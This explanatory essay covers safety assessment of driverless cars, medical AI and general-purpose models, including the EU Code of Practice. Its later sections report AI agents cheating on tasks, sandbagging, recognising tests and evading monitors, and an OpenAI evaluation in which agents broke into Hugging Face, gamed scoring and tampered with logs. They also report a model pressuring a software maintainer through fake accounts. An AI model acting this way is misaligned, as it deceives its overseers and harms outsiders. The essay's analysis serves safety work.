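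*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), filed by Waymo, shows both the value and the limits of monitoring. Waymo traced the fault to an event on 22 September that its monitoring had picked up, and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. But on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while children were boarding, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

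Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after a software fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing. NHTSA hasn't yet decided whether the fix was adequate, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

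In June 2026, a similar problem led Waymo to recall 3,871 cars, which could drive at speed into closed lanes in freeway construction zones. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software may have prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports at least 13 incidents before that recall, and another recall in May over cars that entered flooded roads.

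*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November because of an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars and suspended freeway driving everywhere until it has a better remedy. A separate recall the same day covered cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled them to.

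Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane incidents, so those incidents wouldn't have changed its crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways. But they exposed construction workers to the hazard. Road works, school buses and police officers are ordinary parts of driving that a hazard analysis should cover. The recalls are evidence that monitoring and regulators can reduce a risk after release, and also that the assessment before release missed or underestimated it.

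NHTSA also investigates single crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA reported that the child had minor injuries and opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school. An average human driver might have hit the child too, but a provider should still find out whether the car could reasonably have driven more slowly.

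### Medical devices

Recalls are also the main evidence on AI in medicine. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them in 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

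AI medical devices without reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or patient data, were recalled more often, as one would expect if validation finds errors before sale. Most AI devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which often doesn't require a clinical study.

However, publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events. They may sell more units, which gives users more chances to discover a fault, or they may be under more pressure to launch quickly. The link between validation and recalls could therefore partly reflect what kind of company made the device. Recalls also don't measure harm directly, since a manufacturer that monitors its products carefully may find and correct more faults than a careless one.

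Reports of adverse events are even harder to interpret. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 such reports up to 2023, more than 98% of them about fewer than five devices. The hundreds of other devices probably made more harmful errors than were reported. A doctor who misses a tumour, for example, may never learn that the software missed it too, and so would not report the software's error.

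The reports can still show what goes wrong. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety events and found that 82% involved problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to harm somebody. Testing the algorithm on clean images would have missed most of these problems.

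### The Uber death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

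The hazard analysis had failed, because the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before the car reacted to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the emergency brake Volvo had built into the car. These decisions left the human operator as the main protection, and the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, and Arizona's weak oversight.

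Uber later removed the delay, kept Volvo's braking system active, and put two people in each test car. The accident is weak evidence against safety standards, because Uber had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager at the time, and UL 4600 didn't exist yet. It better illustrates what can happen when a company tests on public roads without a proper assessment.

### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

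Cruise had been through more checks. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

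Pulling over is usually the safe reaction to a minor crash, but not when somebody is under the car. The hazard analysis hadn't adequately covered that case, and testing probably wouldn't have revealed it. Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, the company would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one. An analyst who asked what happens if the car moves off too soon after a collision could have found the hazard without any test driving.

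Reporting also failed, because Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. An authority that depends on a company's own reports can't correct a hazard that the company conceals. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to report in more detail, and it admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

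### Do the standards themselves make systems safer?

No published study appears to compare similar AI systems built with and without a safety standard. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether software is ready for release, and later checks that process against crash data. Crash rates should be low if the process works, but a low rate can't show whether the safety case reduced harm, because there is no otherwise identical fleet without one to compare.

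Comparing companies wouldn't show whether assessed systems cause less harm either. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Zoox asked NHTSA to approve its vehicles and received approval in July 2026, whereas Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs itself and is now under investigation. If one company later had fewer crashes, the reason could be its sensors, routes or engineers rather than the approval procedure.

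A convincing study would have to compare systems that do the same job in similar conditions, where something other than the provider's choice determines which ones follow the standard. Random assignment would be best. California has chosen workplaces for safety inspections at random, and *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared them with similar workplaces that inspectors hadn't visited. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. Regulators could use the same design to test outside assessments of AI systems.

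The study would also have to record enough injuries to show a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a standard halves the injury rate, researchers would need about 49 injuries in the group without the standard and 25 in the group with it. With the invented figures for the warehouse truck, an unprotected truck injures 0.08 people a year, so each group would need about 610 trucks for a year. If the trucks without the standard already met the criterion of 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour, each group would need more than 120,000 trucks. Researchers could count near misses instead, but they would have to install the same recording equipment in both groups. Otherwise the trucks that followed the standard might appear more dangerous only because their providers kept better logs.

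Hiring programs would be easier to study, because wrongful rejections are much more common than crushing injuries. The AI Act's grace period could let researchers compare programs first sold shortly before December 2027 with those first sold shortly after. Providers that hurry to beat the deadline may differ from those that don't, so researchers would need to measure both groups of providers' error rates before and after the duties start. They would also have to run the same applications through each program.

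## Can a general-purpose model be assessed this way?

The warehouse truck, the driverless taxi and the hiring program each do one job. A *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, can write software, explain a blood test and answer a shop's customers. Its provider therefore has trouble with the first step of a risk analysis, which is to state who will use the product and for what.

The later steps become harder too. A general-purpose model has no defined operating conditions like the truck's, so testers can't draw a sample of typical inputs. Nobody knows the model's failure rate for most of the things people do with it. Each release can also do things the previous one couldn't, so old test results may no longer apply.

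Lee and colleagues describe two further problems for companies that build products on somebody else's model. The supplier may update the model without notice, so the company may be using a system it never assessed. Often nobody has certified the human process that the model replaces, so the company can only show that the model does no worse than a process that may have been poor.

### Assessing each use separately

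Khlaaf argued in 2023 that evaluating the risk of general-purpose models is "intractable" without an operational design domain, because the models have too many applications. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf would therefore assess the risk of each intended use of a model separately.

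This works well for many products. A company that uses a language model to sort hospital referrals can state what the model is for, list the hazards and measure the errors. But that assessment wouldn't cover a stranger who asks the same model for help making a weapon. That risk depends on what the model can do, who has access to it and how well its safeguards work, and the model's developer has the most control over all of these. Somebody therefore has to assess the model itself, at least for harms of this kind.

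### Borrowing from established safety cases

Some AI developers and researchers have proposed safety cases for the most capable models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support the idea but criticise its execution. The proposals cite the success of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power as justification, but leave out much of what those industries do. Most focus on the decision to release a finished model, and rely on tests not having found dangerous behaviour. By contrast, engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft engine safe, and the bird-strike test is only one part of the evidence.

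Feakins and colleagues think developers can adopt hazard logs, a named owner for each risk and an analysis of residual risk. In their example, a model could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its training data contain relevant information, and the dataset is too large to remove all of it. The developer therefore uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the risk that training on people's ratings makes the model more inclined to flatter its users.

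The example shows that a developer can document residual risk, but it contains no estimate of how often a dangerous answer would still get through. A reviewer could check that the developer had taken each step, but not whether the steps were enough.

Extreme harms are another difficulty. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest the ALARP rule, but no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the developer would have to keep reducing the risk indefinitely. The rule is usable only once somebody has put a finite value on the harm.

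Established practice can therefore structure an assessment, but it can't supply the missing failure rates. Khlaaf's objection still holds against the broad claim that a model is safe for everything. A claim about one type of harm is easier to assess, because the assessor can describe how the harm would happen and test the steps.

### The EU Code of Practice

European rules for general-purpose models limit the analysis by type of harm instead of by use. The AI Act sets special duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, offers one way to meet the duties. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool, and the code's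 safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

Under the chapter, a provider first identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
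- large and sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It also has to look for other risks, such as those to public mental health or democratic processes, and write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

To analyse a risk, the provider collects information such as records of past incidents, tests the model, and works out how the model could lead to the harm. It then estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a probability distribution or ratings in a risk matrix, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", although Cox found errors in such matrices. Numerical estimates would be hard to justify for an attack that has never happened.

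The provider next decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable *tiers* based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must add a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, the model may improve later, and people may get around the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. It must also add safety measures and repeat the assessment. These measures can include removing dangerous training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first.

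The provider reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the provider must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check how the provider interpreted the results.

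Finally, the provider assigns four responsibilities: overseeing the process, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring that it is adequate. Under the arrangement the Code presumes sufficient, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that the division of responsibilities needs more clarification than the rules on resources and risk culture, and offers a checklist.

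| Step | Warehouse truck | General-purpose model under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the analysis | Intended purpose and operational design domain | Four compulsory risks and any others the provider identifies |
| Estimate | Injuries per hour | Words, a matrix or probabilities |
| Criterion | 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour | Capability tiers, or other criteria for some risks, with a safety margin |
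| Main evidence | Encounters, failures and injuries | Tests of capabilities, behaviour and safeguards |
| Who sets the criterion | The provider | The provider |

The Code uses a stricter meaning of "state of the art" than CEN-CENELEC's draft. In the draft, the term means generally accepted good practice, while in the Code it means the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. A provider that follows the Code therefore can't ignore a better test just because few others use it yet.

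Two exemptions and the provider's choice of evaluator make the requirement for outside evaluation less strict. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model, but the provider chooses them. The provider can proceed without them if a search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. A new model is also exempt if it is similar to a reference model and no riskier. The reference can be a model that was on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment.

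The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office can demand access to models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. They had also assumed that the chapter would cover 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

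### Developers' own thresholds

Several developers had similar frameworks before the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists one each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These frameworks usually require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a known weapon needs better filters and better protection against theft.

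The Code builds on the same principle. A template framework from the evaluation organisation METR (2025) draws mainly on the Code and also on common elements of developers' policies. The Code differs from those policies mainly in accountability. A developer can rewrite its own policy, but a provider following the Code must record how and why its framework changed and give the AI Office the new version within five working days.

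Feakins and colleagues compare capability thresholds to safety integrity levels, which is helpful but incomplete. A safety integrity level limits how often a safeguard may fail, whereas a capability threshold mainly determines when a safeguard becomes necessary. To make the two equivalent, a developer would also have to set a maximum failure rate for safeguards such as its filters.

A threshold based only on capability also leaves out how many people use the model. Suppose a filter lets through 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. If vetted customers make 100 such requests a year, one gets through every ten years on average. If the public makes 100,000, about 100 get through every year with the same model and filter. Capability thresholds are still useful because a developer can measure capability before any harm occurs, but they work better alongside limits on access.

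### What the biology tests can show

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people do dangerous things is to give some people access to it and compare them with people who don't have it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

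A trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. Suppose it had two equal groups and 5% of the people without AI completed the tasks. The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 20%, but only about a 20% chance of detecting an increase to 10%, so a model that doubled novices' success rate would probably have looked harmless. The models tested are also more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

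A trial takes months and developers release models more often than that, so they rely mostly on quicker tests and expert judgement. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns known kinds, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

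Mowshowitz's doubt is reasonable, because a test of one model can't show what the next will be able to do. The Code requires providers to estimate when they will reach the next tier and to run lighter tests at set points during development. These steps would help if capabilities grow steadily, but if capabilities jump, the provider has to rely on the safety margin, and nobody knows how large that should be.

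### How often agents cheat

A model's behaviour is easier to count than its contribution to a weapon. Gray Swan, a security company, uses 25 scenarios to test whether AI agents cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) showed very large differences between models in December.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
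| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures are useful for choosing between models, since Grok 4.7 cheated about 60 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios. They don't give a failure rate for ordinary work. Even a 0.8% cheating rate would be high for an agent with important permissions. If its daily tasks were like the scenarios, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

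The number of scenarios also limits what the results can prove, however often Gray Swan repeats each one. Suppose the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the situations that tempt agents to cheat, and a model cheated in none of them. By the zero-failure rule, the model might still cheat in up to 11% of such situations.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the truck's network, a language model can sometimes tell a test from real use and decide to behave differently. It may *sandbag*, performing worse than it could so that testers underestimate its capabilities, or it may follow rules during a test that it would break elsewhere.

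Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *r* when it doesn't recognise a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the testers will measure

measured rate = (1 − a) × r

Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave in 10% of real tasks but behave well whenever they recognise a test. If the older version recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 90%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 9% and 1%. The newer version appears nine times safer, although both behave the same in real use.

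The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has encountered this problem. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that, in a replayed scenario, newer Claude models attacked a target less often than an older one had and more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may have recognised the scenario as a test. Testers can compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

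Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a sensible way to look for this, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that the method is becoming less useful. The most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI also told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, and recent models evaded detection more often than earlier ones when the monitor saw only their actions. AISI adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

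The Code requires providers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. They must use strong methods to bring out what the model can do, and give it the tools it would have in expected use. More realistic tests should be harder for the model to recognise as tests. Providers can also monitor a model after release, but by then it can already cause harm.

### When the test causes the harm

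Realistic tests can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. During the testing, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was a research model for internal use only. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and gained access to the internet.

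Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026, same title), the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The test therefore endangered outsiders and could also have given its developers false results.

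OpenAI had several chances to stop it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models in a test environment reach the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents using an improvised message board |
| 7 to 13 July | About 1,200 agents in separate environments use a message board, and about 700 of them join the attack |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is the source for the May observation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided after the June alert that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

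The same month, AISI also had an incident while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the attacks, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do.

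Both incidents happened under conditions that testers have good reasons to choose. Safeguards can hide what a model can do, so under the Code, evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Internet access makes a test more realistic. But combining minimal safeguards with internet access removes much of what normally protects outsiders, so the provider needs to analyse the test's risks before starting.

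The hierarchy of risk control also applies here. The safest design gives the agents simulated targets, no route to the internet and no shared infrastructure. At OpenAI the agents had separate environments, but weaknesses in shared infrastructure undermined the separation for many of them at once, which is a common-cause failure. The agents should also have no access to the scoring system or logs. The next control in the hierarchy is a monitor, preferably one that can stop the test automatically.

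Procedures come last, and the June decision shows why they need a fixed rule. On-call staff had to decide whether an ambiguous alert justified interrupting an expensive evaluation. If OpenAI had decided beforehand that any unauthorised contact between agents would end the test, the staff wouldn't have had to make that choice. Some tests would then stop because of harmless errors, but this would do little harm compared with an attack on another company.

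Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI made changes along these lines, with stronger isolation for code that models write and individual reviews before paused work could resume. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold. After incidents in outside evaluators' tests, OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees with them on scope, internet access and lowered safeguards.

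Better isolation won't correct the behaviour. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which may help explain why they did so in the test. METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also suggests retraining models without parts of the data to find which parts cause the behaviour. Retraining a large model would be expensive, but without it a developer may only be guessing at the cause.

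Authorities also need to hear about such incidents quickly. The Code gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and directs them to consider near misses when they update their assessments. But The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in, presumably because OpenAI had never put it on the market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. A reporting duty that starts only when a model goes on sale would miss accidents in the testing that is supposed to come before release.
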